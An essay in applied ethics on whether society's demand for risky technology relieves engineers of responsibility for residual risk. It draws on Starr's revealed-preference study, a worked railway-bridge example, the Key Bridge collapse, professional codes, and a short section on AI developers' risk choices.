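# Whether the Public's Willingness to Accept Engineering Risk Shifts Responsibility Away from Engineers

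## The question, and the meanings of risk, acceptance and responsibility

When a bridge, aircraft, power station or piece of software fails, it can injure people who had no part in designing it. Careful engineering reduces this danger but does not remove it. A central question in engineering ethics, the branch of applied philosophy that deals with engineers' duties, is who is responsible for the danger that remains. Professional codes suggest that the engineer is. *Risk and Responsibility* (van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist, 2013) quotes as typical the code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, which requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public".

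A rival answer, the transfer argument, starts from public demand. People want fast trains and cheap power, and they keep buying, using and voting for them even though they know in a general way that such things sometimes fail. On this view, the public has accepted the risk, and responsibility for it moves from engineers to society.

Parts of the question come up after large accidents. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. In *Don't Blame Engineering*, the structural engineer Jon Schmidt (2010) called the disaster a failure of management more than of engineering. He argued that engineers always work with incomplete information and limited money, that progress involves an occasional serious failure, and that some risks "must be grudgingly accepted". He does not say who must accept them, which is much of what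 the dispute is about.

### Risk and uncertainty

In ordinary speech a risk is the possibility of harm. Technical fields use the word more narrowly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common meanings. They include an unwanted event, its probability, and its "expectation value", which is the probability multiplied by the severity. Engineers mostly use expectation value. It makes different dangers comparable, but it leaves out things that many people care about. A 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies has an expectation value of 0.001 deaths, while a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die has an expectation value of 0.0005. By this measure the second risk is half as bad, so anyone who would do more to avoid it has to justify that on other grounds.

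The distinction between risk and uncertainty matters more for responsibility. Placani and Broadhead's *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations* recounts that in 1921 the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot. Some decision theorists add a third term, "ignorance", for cases in which nobody can list the possible outcomes, but uncertainty in the broad sense includes those cases too.

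The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, strictly speaking, only textbook dice and coins have known probabilities, so anyone who treats a real decision as one "under risk" is simplifying it. The simplification is sound for a component with a long, well-documented record of use, but much less so for a new type of component, whose failure rate is an expert's estimate. A public that accepts a one-in-a-million chance of death has accepted something definite, but it is far less clear what the public accepts when the engineers themselves cannot put a figure on the danger.

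### Acceptance and acceptability

Risk acceptance means that people tolerate a risk, choose it, or do not resist it. Risk acceptability is the moral question of whether exposing people to the risk is justified, regardless of what they tolerate. Sales figures and surveys are evidence about acceptance, but they are not enough to show that a risk is acceptable.

Ross and Athanassoulis (2010), in *The Social Nature of Engineering and Its Implications for Risk Taking*, warn against inferring that a risk is morally acceptable because people accept it. In rational choice theory, they write, "acceptable" always means acceptable to a particular decision maker, given what that person wants. Moral acceptability also requires scrutiny of those wants. They add that people are cavalier about engineered products, from the iPhone to the Channel Tunnel, and suspect that ignorance, some of it wilful, explains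 much of this. A community can also refuse a risk that others could fairly ask it to bear.

One explanation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy for why exposing someone to a risk needs justification is that each person has a right not to be endangered by the actions of others. The right cannot be absolute, since every resident could then forbid everyone else to drive through town. The difficulty is determining in which of many cases it should yield. The transfer argument amounts to one answer, that people have waived the right through their demand.

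Engineers cannot avoid the question by aiming for perfect safety. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist explain that absolute safety is usually impossible and undesirable, because removing risks costs money and compromises other aims of a design. They therefore propose calling a device safe when its risks are acceptable. A duty of safety then becomes a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and someone has to set that level. The risk that remains after the required precautions is the residual risk. The transfer argument is most plausible for residual risk, since demand for a product is hardly demand for a version without the required precautions.

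### Three positions in a risky decision

Ross and Athanassoulis distinguish three positions people can hold. The decision maker has the information, weighs the alternatives and decides whether to take the risk. The harm bearer may suffer from the outcome, and the potential beneficiary may gain from it.

A gambler who bets her own money makes the decision, stands to gain and bears the risk, so she has no complaint against anyone if she loses an honest game. The arrangement becomes worse as these three roles are divided among different people. In their view, it is worst when the decision maker also stands to gain while someone else may get hurt. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, builds a practical method on the same three roles, in which the analyst identifies who holds each one and then looks for ethically problematic combinations.

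Engineering pulls the positions apart almost by definition. Schmidt's *Changing the Paradigm for Engineering Ethics* (2014) assigns them as follows: the engineer decides, the public is often in harm's way, and the employer or client presumably gains. This is a little too neat. The public usually gains as well. Ross and Athanassoulis describe those at risk from engineering projects as, on the whole, a subset of those who benefit, which makes them "mildly complicit". But danger and benefit do not spread in the same way. Everyone on the grid enjoys electricity, while only the people who live beside a power cable have to worry about it coming loose. (Ordinary driving, where most people both impose the danger and share it, is much closer to the gambler's case.)

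Schmidt concedes that engineers rarely have the authority to set the acceptable level of risk by themselves, and in his response to the oil spill he had complained that market-driven priorities govern most technical choices. He does not think this absolves engineers. But because "the decision maker" in engineering is often several people with different powers, anyone who argues that responsibility shifts has to specify which of them is relieved of it.

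The engineer also cannot ask the people who would bear the harm for their consent, because they are numerous and the engineer does not and cannot know who they will be. As a substitute, Ross and Athanassoulis suggest that the engineer consider whether any reasonable person could object to the exposure. This is a test of acceptability, and an exposure can fail it even when the actual public is content.

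### Four senses of responsibility

Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist list nine senses of "responsibility". Four bear directly on the dispute: causing harm, deserving blame for it, owing compensation for it, and having a duty to prevent it. "Shifting responsibility" means something different in each of these senses.

Causing harm is the simplest sense of responsibility. Placani and Broadhead imagine that Julia breaks a window because James has pushed her. She caused the breakage but does not deserve blame. Causal responsibility cannot shift, because it is a fact about what happened. Public enthusiasm for a bridge does not change which beam gave way, and public demand can at most be another cause.

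Blame requires more, and Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist list the conditions philosophers usually set: the person was capable of acting responsibly, contributed causally, did something wrong, acted freely, and knew or should have known what would result. Engineers who have identified a risk usually meet the knowledge condition, but it is less clear that they have done something wrong. An engineer who exposes others to an unacceptable risk is reckless if they know it is unacceptable, and negligent if they are unaware of the risk but should have known about it. Public acceptance could clear the engineer if it helps to make the exposure permissible, but it would not transfer the blame to society. Society would have to meet the same conditions, and a public that never knew the odds and never decided anything as a body does not obviously meet them, so no one may be to blame.

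Liability, by contrast, is the duty to pay for or repair harm. It can exist without fault, as when the law makes an employer answer for an employee's offence. Legislatures, courts and insurers can shift it from one party to another. The cost may fall on whoever created the risk, on society through social insurance, or, if nobody else pays, on the victim.

The duty to prevent harm concerns future harm and often comes with a role. In another of Placani and Broadhead's examples, the night manager of a supermarket must make sure the shelves are full, even if a careless clerk has dropped the groceries. Several people can hold such a duty at once, so a regulator's duty to inspect does not cancel the designer's duty to calculate. The duty could move entirely to society only if someone in society could do the work, and train passengers cannot check a weld. Society's acceptance of a risk might therefore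 make it responsible for compensation but not for prevention.

### An invented example: the railway bridge

Ross and Athanassoulis describe an engineer who must decide how much stress a city railway bridge should withstand, knowing that too little strength endangers passengers and neighbours and too much wastes money. The version of the case below, including its numbers, is invented.

A public authority wants a bridge that will stand for 100 years. The engineer offers one design that withstands the load expected once in 1,000 years, and a more expensive one that withstands the load expected once in 10,000 years. If p is the chance of exceeding the design load in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance of exceeding it at least once in 100 years is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This is about 9.5% for the cheaper bridge and about 1% for the stronger one. An authority that builds ten of the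 cheaper bridges, at sites far enough apart to be independent, faces a 63% chance that at least one will meet a load above its limit within the century, which is a higher risk than "once in 1,000 years" suggests.

A bridge may survive a load above its design load, because engineers commonly add a safety factor that makes it strong enough for two or three times the load they predict. They do this partly to guard against dangers to which nobody can assign a probability. The value of p is also uncertain, because no one has 10,000 years of records.

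Suppose the authority buys the cheaper bridge. Who chose the 9.5%? The passengers wanted a railway, and some of them voted for the politicians who paid for it, but they never saw the figure and nobody offered them the stronger bridge at a higher fare. If anyone chose the level in the full sense, it was the authority, which based its choice on its budget. The engineer had no power to spend the money, but drew up the two options and produced the numbers, which the authority could not check.

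In year 60 the load comes and the bridge falls. Its limited strength is one of the causes, whoever chose it. If the design met the standards of its day and the engineer had explained the 100-year figure, perhaps nobody is to blame. If the engineer had let the authority take "once in 1,000 years" to mean "never", a charge of negligence seems fair. The authority may owe compensation in both cases. The passengers never held the duty to inspect the bridge over those 60 years.

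Real standards use similar numbers. *NTSB Francis Scott Key Bridge Investigation Urgent Recommendations*, a presentation by the US Federal Highway Administration, gives the maximum yearly frequency of collapse from ship collisions as 0.0001 for critical bridges and 0.001 for typical ones. These figures are for collapse itself, not for a load. The bridge's owner, not the public, accepts the risk. The owner decides which class applies, "to establish risk acceptance", and may consult the police, fire services and local agencies.

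A risk limit is of little use if nobody checks bridges against it. On March 26, 2024, the container ship Dali lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, and the collapse killed six construction workers. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the bridge's risk of collapse had been almost 30 times the threshold for critical bridges, and called for 68 other bridges to be assessed (NTSB, 2025). That risk is close to 0.003 a year, or roughly a one in four chance of collapse over a century at a constant rate. The bridge was built before the guidance that set the threshold. The association of state highway officials that wrote the guidance had urged owners in 1991 and again in 2009 to assess existing bridges, but the Maryland Transportation Authority had not assessed this one. Drivers crossed it every day, but they can hardly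 have accepted a level of risk that its owner had never calculated.

There is disagreement about whether engineers should help to set such levels. In STRUCTURE magazine's *Risk and Responsibility*, Schmidt answers with a "resounding" yes, noting that engineers and non-engineers write the standards together and that the individual engineer must still exercise judgment in each case. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist are more cautious. They think engineers can rely on legitimate standards where these exist, and a railway bridge would be such a case. In their view, a radically new technology has no such standards, so engineers take on some of the judgment about what is acceptable, though not alone.

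There are three competing answers to the general question. On the transfer view, a society that demands a technology and keeps using it takes over responsibility for its residual risk. On the retention view, engineers stay responsible whatever the public tolerates, because they know most, control the design and have taken on a duty of safety. The philosopher Michael Davis traces that duty to the code that engineers subscribe to by joining the profession. On the conditional sharing view, society takes on part of the responsibility, but only if conditions such as honest disclosure and a real say in the decision are met.

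## The case that responsibility passes to society

Written out in steps, the transfer argument has four premises:

1. Engineers cannot make innovation free of risk.
2. Society knows this and still demands innovation.
3. Society takes the benefits.
4. Whoever chooses a risk for its benefits answers for the harm that comes of it.

The conclusion is that society, rather than the engineers, answers for the harm that innovation causes.

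Few people dispute that innovation is risky. The claims about demand and benefit are factual, and they depend on what "society" means, since customers, voters, companies and governments want different things. The last premise is the moral one. Its appeal comes from cases like that of a gambler who loses her own money in an honest game, and the argument in effect treats society as if it were that gambler.

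Even if all four premises are true, they do not show that society is responsible "rather than the engineers". If two drivers agree to race on a public road and one of them hits a pedestrian, both chose the risk and both are responsible for the harm. Similarly, society's choice to accept a risk does not by itself release the engineers who also chose it. To clear engineers completely, the argument also has to assume that responsibility is a fixed quantity, so that engineers lose whatever society takes on. That is roughly true of liability, because a victim's losses need to be compensated only once, but not of blame or the duty to prevent harm.

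So there are three different conclusions someone might draw:

- Engineers bear no responsibility. This depends on the extra assumption.
- Engineers and society share responsibility. The four premises are enough for this, as long as engineers also had some choice.
- Engineers are blameless for residual risk only. This is the easiest conclusion to defend, and it leaves them answerable for any required precaution that they failed to take.

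### Engineers who argue from public demand

Schmidt wrote his article on the Gulf oil spill in reply to an editorial in Engineering News-Record, a construction industry magazine. The blog post *Oil and the Liberal Arts* (2010) quotes the editorial's headline, "The Gulf Oil-Spill Disaster Is Engineering's Shame". The editors granted that fragmented decision-making within and among companies complicated the matter, but held that engineers, as professionals, have an obligation to the greater good of society.

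Schmidt (2010) answered with an account of how engineers work. He took from Billy Koen, a retired engineering professor, the idea that engineers rely on heuristics, which are plausible and useful rules that nobody can prove and that may fail. Heuristics work only within limits, which are often unknown. He also took from the engineer and historian Henry Petroski the paradox that engineers who anticipate failure find the limit and stay within it, while a long run of successes leaves them unaware of it until a project goes slightly too far and fails.

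This version of the first premise is stronger than the usual one. Some risks remain because nobody can identify them before something breaks, and more money would not have removed them. Schmidt concludes that occasional significant failures are "the price of progress", and that people should learn from them instead of assigning blame. But a buyer normally agrees to a price and pays it, whereas the 11 workers who died on the rig suffered far more than the motorists who wanted the oil.

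Schmidt's complaint about market-driven priorities draws on Steven Goldman, a humanities professor who describes the "social captivity" of engineering. In Schmidt's summary, even decision makers who trained as engineers generally follow their organisation's priorities, and non-engineers use engineering selectively for their own ends. Under the transfer argument, engineers are not responsible for risks they do not choose. On Goldman's account, however, managers and clients make the choice, which is a reason to shift responsibility from the engineer to the company but not from the company to the public.

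George Bugliarello (1991), in *The Social Function of Engineering*, comes closer to putting society itself in charge. He argues that society, through its organisations and demands, makes complex technology possible and stimulates its development. He sees engineers as cogs in this system who mostly yield to the pressures of one social group or another. But he observes that large, unorganised populations can only use technologies, not create them, and that corporations and government bodies are the most effective at mobilising technology for their own needs. The people who use a product may therefore have had little influence on how safe it is. Bugliarello still expects engineers to avoid dangerous side effects and plan for failure, so in his view engineers and society share responsibility.

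In *Sampler*, a selection of quotations from his books, Samuel Florman writes that engineers could easily design redundant safety features into their products and that expense is the only obstacle. Their work would be simpler, he says, if their fellow citizens asked for safety whatever the cost, "but the people do not say this". He also challenges those who "enjoy the benefits of technology but refuse to accept responsibility for its consequences".

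Florman is surely right that people do not want safety at any price, but it does not follow that they want the level they got. Someone who would not pay ten times the fare for a safer train might gladly have paid 5% more, and usually nobody asks them. Florman does not excuse engineers either. He calls the profession relatively powerless, since engineers neither make the laws nor have the money, yet he lists a willingness to accept responsibility among the main elements of the engineering view. He complains that the public wants none of the responsibility, which is different from saying that it should have all of it.

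There is also a democratic argument for leaving the choice to society. In *Risk and Democracy*, a 1979 address to engineers, the federal appeals judge David Bazelon (1980) argued that value choices about risk belong to the public and its elected representatives, and that experts should not "arrogate the decisions to themselves". On his view, an engineer would overstep by privately deciding that people ought to have a safer and more expensive railway than the one their representatives approved. If it would be wrong to override the public's choice, it seems unfair to blame the engineer for respecting it.

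This is probably the best reason to think that public acceptance matters morally, because it rests on who has the authority to decide and not just on what people tolerate. But Bazelon also held that experts have a duty to disclose their risk estimates, assumptions and doubts. He quoted a letter from a professor of nuclear engineering, who wrote that engineers accept an uncertain level of risk because their decisions must be quick to be cost-effective, and that the public's values often differ from theirs. Where the professor is right, the premise about demand is wrong, because it is the engineers who tolerate the risk and the public who objects.

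None of these writers claims that engineers bear no responsibility at all. The closest position is the "contractarian" view, which the engineer Taft Broome reported in a 1986 newspaper article after chairing a committee that was trying to write a common ethics code for the American engineering societies. On this view, engineers owe only what their contracts require, and they have no contract with the public about safety. They would therefore have no duty to the public, whether or not the public wanted the technology.

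Another engineer on the committee thought that safety had to be balanced against other interests. Broome asked what rule set the balance, and the engineer replied that you just know a balance when you see it. That leaves the choice to the engineer's intuition, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that society has made it.

In a later work, *The End of Engineering*, Schmidt (2014) holds that engineers take on responsibility for determining which dangers matter, deciding how to deal with them, and informing everyone who needs to know. An engineer who skips any of this cannot excuse the resulting harm as a necessary part of progress. Schmidt's position is therefore best read as the claim about residual risk, the risk that remains after engineers have met these responsibilities.

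### Starr's attempt to measure what society accepts

The premise that society accepts the risks of innovation needs evidence, and in 1969 Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and the dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to supply some. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he used revealed preference, a method that infers what people accept from what they do rather than what they say. He reasoned that society had reached acceptable balances between benefit and social cost by trial, error and later correction. If so, accident statistics record those balances.

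In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) examined Starr's study in detail. They quote its assumptions that national accident records are good enough to reveal consistent patterns, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to be useful for prediction. Starr counted only accidental deaths as harm. He first compared miners' accident rates with their wages. Then he estimated the risk and yearly benefit per person of several activities, sorted the activities into voluntary and involuntary, and plotted risk against benefit. For electric power, he based the benefit on how much national income would fall without electricity. This came to about $1,000 per person, or almost a quarter of US output per head.

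He drew three tentative findings from the plots:

- The risk that people accept rises roughly with the third power of the benefit (R ∝ B³). An activity that is worth twice as much can be eight times as dangerous.
- People accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones.
- The death rate from disease seems to serve as a psychological yardstick for how much other risk is acceptable.

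If these findings held up, they would considerably strengthen the transfer argument. A society whose tolerance for risk rises steadily with the benefit appears to weigh and choose its risks. The gap between voluntary and involuntary risks helps the argument less. Hardly anyone chooses the local power station the way a climber chooses a mountain, and many of the risks that engineers impose on bystanders are similarly involuntary. By Starr's own figures, the public has accepted only a small amount of such risk.

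Otway and Cohen repeated the analysis with the same data and got different results. They pointed out that miners would earn a basic wage even if the work were safe, so they subtracted $2.00 an hour to isolate the part of the wage that might compensate for danger. The cubic relation then became essentially a straight line. For voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8 rather than 3.

For involuntary activities, Starr had four data points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen left it out, they found that accepted risk rose with roughly the sixth power of benefit, so doubling the benefit multiplies the accepted risk by about 64. Their fitted lines for voluntary and involuntary activities also cross, so no single ratio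 such as 1,000 describes the gap. They had little confidence in their own curves, because moving a single point changes them drastically.

The level of acceptable risk depends heavily on how the benefit is estimated. For electric power, Otway and Cohen based their estimate on the output of the utility industry and got about $100 per person instead of $1,000. They did not claim that their figure was correct. But if acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold cut in the benefit reduces the acceptable risk a thousandfold, which is as large as the whole gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

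Otway and Cohen had similar doubts about using disease as a yardstick for risk. Starr had noted that more people took up motoring as it became safer, until almost everyone took part and the risk had settled near that of disease. He interpreted this as society's judgment on the risk. Otway and Cohen replied that disposable income had grown about fourfold while participation grew about sevenfold, so people may have bought cars because they could finally afford them.

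A more basic problem is that people act on the risks they perceive, and accident records contain only the actual ones. A buyer who thinks a product is ten times safer than it is has not accepted its real risk in any useful sense. (Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues later tested Starr's conclusions by asking people directly.)

Starr claimed less than some of his readers did. In January 1970 the Stanford biologist Joshua Lederberg criticised Starr's study in a newspaper column. Starr had counted four deaths a year for each conventional power station of a million kilowatts, and Lederberg objected to using that toll as a criterion for nuclear plants. He wrote that he could pay extra for safe wiring and well-kept appliances at home, and that what he spent fairly measured what safety was worth to him. But he could not buy himself a safer nuclear plant, and was not sure where he could emigrate to avoid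 one. He wanted the burden of risk for untried technologies to shift from a "helpless consumer public" to those who sponsor and profit from them, the opposite of the shift that the transfer argument proposes.

Starr protested in a letter from UCLA that he had described the historical balance between benefit and risk in an approximate and exploratory way, and had not tried to establish or advocate social values or use the study to promote nuclear power. He added that Lederberg's point about safety at home was relevant to the difference between voluntary and involuntary risks, but not to the comparison of power stations. The letter limits what anyone can conclude from the study. Even a perfect version of Starr's curve would show which risks society has tolerated, but the transfer argument also has to show that tolerating them relieves somebody of responsibility.

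### The lorry driver and the Russian roulette player

Ordinary driving offers better support, at least for residual risk. Ross and Athanassoulis borrow a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful driver of a well-serviced lorry hits and kills a child. Williams argues that the driver will and should feel regret, even though he is not responsible for the death. The driver knew that a child might run into the road, but he had done everything the rules for managing this danger required, and he could have removed the residual risk only by giving up driving. Ross and Athanassoulis tentatively suggest that he is not responsible because all drivers and pedestrians accept the residual risks of driving as reasonable.

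They contrast him with the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of a man who plays Russian roulette with another person's life. That man seems to have done wrong even if the gun does not fire. The victim did not know about the risk and had no part in it, and the player's only reason was his own gratification.

The number of people in danger cannot explain the difference, since a driver endangers a great many people and the roulette player only one. Probability explains part of it. One pull of the trigger with one bullet in six chambers kills one time in six, and Ross and Athanassoulis agree that responsibility for harm generally grows with its probability. But a player with a thousand-chamber gun would still wrong his victim. They propose that responsibility for exposing someone to a risk depends on four features:

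- whether the goal is worthy;
- whether the risk is routine, in the sense that people broadly agree it is a normal part of life;
- whether the risk-taker and the people exposed share the burden;
- whether those exposed are complicit in the risk, for instance because they benefit from it and have built their lives around it, or are to blame for getting caught up in it.

Driving does well on all four criteria, while Russian roulette fails them all. Almost everyone gains from driving, people choose their homes and jobs on the assumption that they can drive, and drivers face the danger that they create. Ross and Athanassoulis make an exception for the lifelong pedestrian.

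The person who dies is a child, and a small child has not accepted the residual risks of anything, a difficulty this explanation does not address. If the driver is innocent, it must be because a society may reasonably allow careful driving, given what everyone, including children, gets out of it. The driver's innocence therefore depends on the risk being acceptable, and people's acceptance of it is at most evidence of that.

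Another of Thomson's examples, which Ross and Athanassoulis also discuss, challenges the premise that whoever chooses a risk is responsible for the harm. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has no complaint. Someone who walks home along a dangerous street called Unpleasant Way and gets mugged has been careless, but the mugger has still wronged him. He took the risk knowingly and for a benefit, but that doesn't excuse the mugger. People who choose a risk seem to give up their complaint about bad luck, but not about what someone else did wrong. Similarly, passengers who knowingly use a railway may have no grievance if a flawless design fails in a freak storm, but they do have one if the engineer miscalculated.

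Some engineering projects, such as railways and power grids, resemble driving fairly closely. Their goals are worthy, people treat them as normal, and most of those exposed to the danger also benefit. But the danger is shared less evenly than in driving, because it falls mostly on people who live nearby, and the designer may not be one of them.

Ross and Athanassoulis find no consensus that nuclear power is a routine risk, as driving is. They accept that a malfunction is relatively unlikely, but people disagree about how bad the worst case would be and how cautious to be. They add that a risk's status can change with the alternatives. Fossil fuels used to look like the safe option, but global warming has made that much less clear, so nuclear power could yet become a routine risk.

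The comparison with driving fits new technologies least well, which is a problem for an argument about innovation. People have not had time to organise their lives around these technologies or to agree that their dangers are normal. The lorry driver could also show that he had kept to speed limits and maintenance rules that other people had worked out over decades. Without such rules, it is hard to define the residual risk of a new technology, and engineers have a large say in what counts as residual.

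Ross and Athanassoulis think engineers may treat as routine some risks that would be extraordinary for anyone else. They justify this by engineers' knowledge and professional values, and doubt that public enthusiasm could justify it. In their view, engineers may take such risks because they accept a special responsibility for safety, so an engineer who gave up that responsibility would also lose the permission.

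### The argument applied to AI

The four premises also apply fairly well to AI. Developers cannot fully predict how a general-purpose model will fail, and people still use and benefit from such models, although polls on AI suggest that use is a poor indicator of approval. Khlaaf and West (2025), both of the AI Now Institute, describe two arguments of this kind in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, but they write as opponents of both.

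Khlaaf and West attribute one such argument to "AI technologists", by which they mean mainly industry labs and organisations focused on AI safety. These technologists argue that the United States is in an arms race with China and needs to adopt AI quickly to keep its lead, even in defence and critical infrastructure. They say the whole country would gain from that lead, so it should tolerate more risk from AI than it has from other technologies. Khlaaf and West think the claimed benefit is unsubstantiated and that hasty adoption would weaken US security.

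The other argument, which Khlaaf and West attribute only to "some", is that an AI system is safe enough if it performs as well as an average human. This resembles Starr's reasoning because it treats the rate of error that society already tolerates as a limit society has chosen. Khlaaf and West object that AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. A hospital that has learned to catch the mistakes of tired doctors may not catch those of a model, even if the model makes no more mistakes than the doctors do.

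Khlaaf and West also use Starr's later work against AI developers. Starr recommended an upper limit for the risk from nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of routine living. But he held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with quantifying the risk, and he regarded decision-making by experts as a mark of an autocratic society. According to Khlaaf and West, no legislature or other rule-making body has yet agreed on what level of risk from AI is tolerable, and technologists have been setting the level themselves. If they are right, the transfer argument counts against AI developers, because it assigns responsibility for harm to whoever chooses a risk for its benefits, and the developers are choosing the risk and expect to profit from it.

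## The case that engineers remain responsible

Engineers might still be responsible for a technology's risks even if the public wants it and knows roughly how often such technologies fail. One reason is that concern for safety is part of an engineer's role, much as concern for patients is part of a doctor's. Another is that engineers have agreed to answer for what they build, and public demand does not cancel that agreement. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other.

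### What the role adds

Ross and Athanassoulis start from the definitions of engineering that professional bodies publish. These definitions include a purpose, such as improving the quality of life, as well as a kind of knowledge. A torturer may use knowledge of anatomy skilfully, but he is not practising medicine, because medicine is for the good of the patient. They argue that engineering likewise exists for the good of human beings and aims at innovation that is both safe and efficient.

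According to Ross and Athanassoulis, people who join a profession such as medicine or engineering acquire role obligations, which are moral duties that come with a position in an institution. A doctor should treat the victims of an epidemic at some risk to herself, although nobody expects this of a passer-by. Similarly, an engineer has stronger reasons than a salesperson to worry about strangers' safety. Ross and Athanassoulis think this is why people entrust bridges to engineers and not to developers or entrepreneurs.

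The appeal to definitions is the weak part of this argument, because the profession wrote the definitions, and an engineer who designs a dangerous car to save money has still done engineering, only badly. The philosopher Caroline Whitbeck offers a better basis in *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering*. She argues that outsiders cannot judge professional work. Even if she could guide a surgeon's hand, she writes, she would not know what to do. Patients therefore need trustworthy surgeons, just as train passengers need trustworthy engineers.

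Whitbeck also contrasts professional responsibility with the official tasks of a job. A company can transfer an official task entirely from one employee to another. In her view, moral responsibilities do not transfer this way, and an engineer whose job description leaves out safety must still draw attention to safety problems. If she is right, public demand cannot remove the engineer's duty to prevent harm.

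Engineers' responsibility extends to dangers the public has never considered. Engineers have learned from accidents to ask whether a product is safe when people misuse it. Whitbeck gives the example of children who play "house" in clothes dryers. Few parents who bought a dryer could have accepted that risk, because few had thought of it.

To support their suspicion that public enthusiasm rests partly on ignorance, Ross and Athanassoulis mention flying, which they say must be "incredibly risky" even though most passengers are unconcerned. This is a poor example, because commercial flying is one of the safest ways to travel and passengers are about right to be unconcerned. But few of them have looked up the accident rate, and they are calm because they assume that the engineers, pilots and inspectors have done their jobs. Since passengers accept the risk because they trust engineers to take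 care, their acceptance can hardly excuse engineers from doing so.

### Testing a design by reasonable objections

Ross and Athanassoulis propose judging an exposure by whether any reasonable person could object to it, rather than by consent. They think a good reason for objecting should probably decide the matter.

The invented railway bridge shows how this might work. Over 100 years, the cheaper design has a 9.5% chance of being overloaded, and the stronger one has a 1% chance. If an overload destroys the bridge one time in four and the collapse kills 40 people, the stronger design saves 0.085 × 0.25 × 40, or about 0.85 lives, over the century.

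If the stronger bridge costs $1 million more, it saves lives at about $1.2 million each. A family that lives beneath the bridge and never takes the train could reasonably object to the cheaper design, and a taxpayer could hardly reply that $1 million is too much for a city railway to spend on the stronger one. The engineer should recommend the stronger bridge, even if the neighbours would be content with either design.

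Suppose the stronger bridge costs an extra $100 million, or about $117 million per life saved. Taxpayers have a good objection to it, since hospitals could save many more people with the money. The family still has an objection to the cheaper bridge, because the danger falls on them and not on most taxpayers. If any reasonable objection is enough to reject an option, both designs must be rejected. Building nothing may have to be rejected too, because travellers would have to use the roads, which may be more dangerous.

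The test therefore needs a way to compare objections, but Ross and Athanassoulis do not offer a rule. They say that telling reasonable objections from unreasonable ones is a skill, which engineers learn by watching people who do it well and by gradually taking on more responsibility. That may be true, but it is close to what the engineer told Broome, that you just know a balance when you see it. The test is also little help under uncertainty. If nobody can estimate the chance of an overload, neither the family nor the taxpayers know how strong their objection is.

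It helps more in ruling out bad designs than in choosing among decent ones. Nobody could reasonably defend leaving out a $5,000 drain that keeps the steel from rusting.

### Professional codes and AI developers

Davis (2021) writes in *Engineering and ethics* that most engineering codes today declare public health, safety and welfare "paramount", and that many questions in the field concern what "public", "safety" and "paramount" mean. Engineers also owe their clients and employers confidentiality, and Whitbeck cites the priority of public safety over confidentiality as an example of the guidance that codes give. "Paramount" makes sense as a rule about which duty comes first in a conflict, but it cannot mean that engineers must add safety without limit. Ross and Athanassoulis reject a rigid rule of "safety first" and expect engineers to balance safety against other goals.

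Many American engineers in manufacturing work without a licence, yet few people would conclude that a car designer has no duty of safety. Most AI developers need no licence either, but that alone does not show that the rule exempts them. The university textbook *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* treats protecting and promoting public welfare as the core moral commitment of computer scientists as well as engineers. This is evidence of what teachers expect of programmers, though it does not show that programmers have accepted the commitment.

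Whether the rule binds AI developers depends on where the duty comes from. If it comes from joining a profession with a code, it does not bind a researcher who trained in mathematics and never joined an engineering society. If it exists because outsiders cannot check the work, AI developers seem to have it at least as much as engineers do, since hardly anyone who uses a large model could tell whether its developer had tested it properly. A company also takes on part of the duty when it publicly promises to make its models safe, even if its staff do not call themselves engineers.

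AI developers mostly lack the support that a shared professional code provides. A company can rewrite its own promise, and a researcher who refuses to do something unsafe cannot tell her employer that every other member of her profession would also refuse.

### Seven arguments against holding engineers responsible

In *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, Davis (2010) compares people who attribute engineers' actions to technology, the organisation or society to the egg thief in an old joke, who answers a farmer asking who is in his henhouse, "Ain't no one here but us chickens!" Davis identifies seven arguments that technology or organisation makes it impossible to hold engineers responsible. He says they all assume that some fact about the situation settles who is responsible, and argues that people can also become responsible by taking responsibility.

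Davis first argues that responsibility does not always require fault. In his example, which resembles the lorry driver's case, he hits a cat while driving. He is not at fault, but he thinks he should still pull over and see whether he can help. Engineers go further, because they accept duties to solve problems they did not even cause.

The argument from **many hands** comes from Dennis Thompson, who argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome. Davis replies that this is mostly a problem for outsiders, because a committee member knows how she voted. People can also take responsibility without knowing what difference they made, as President Truman did when he said, "The buck stops here".

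Davis's account works well for the duty to explain a failure and put it right. It works less well for blame, because a manager who accepts the blame for a colleague's carelessness does not become careless by doing so. It also depends on someone accepting responsibility. If everyone on a project declines, the victims, who are outsiders, still face Thompson's problem. Davis's best answer is probably that engineers have already accepted responsibility as a profession, so an individual engineer is not free to decline it.

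The argument from individual ignorance is that nobody can be responsible for a project that nobody fully understands. Davis quotes Florman, who wrote in 1978 that the designer of a rapid transit system cannot also become an expert in acoustics, urban planning and the habits of woodland birds. Davis replies that engineers have a responsibility to try to find out what they need to know to do a good job. He adds that ignorance of the outcome, which he considers rare, frees them from blame, but they still have to account for what happened and work out how to prevent it from happening again.

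His main example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer that killed three patients and seriously burned three others. The causes included at least two software errors, a faulty microswitch, the absence of hardware interlocks and, in at least two cases, negligence by hospitals. The manufacturer had to begin its investigation before anyone knew who was at fault. For Davis, starting such an investigation is already a way of taking responsibility. (Whether anyone deserves blame for a failure that nobody could have foreseen is a harder question.)

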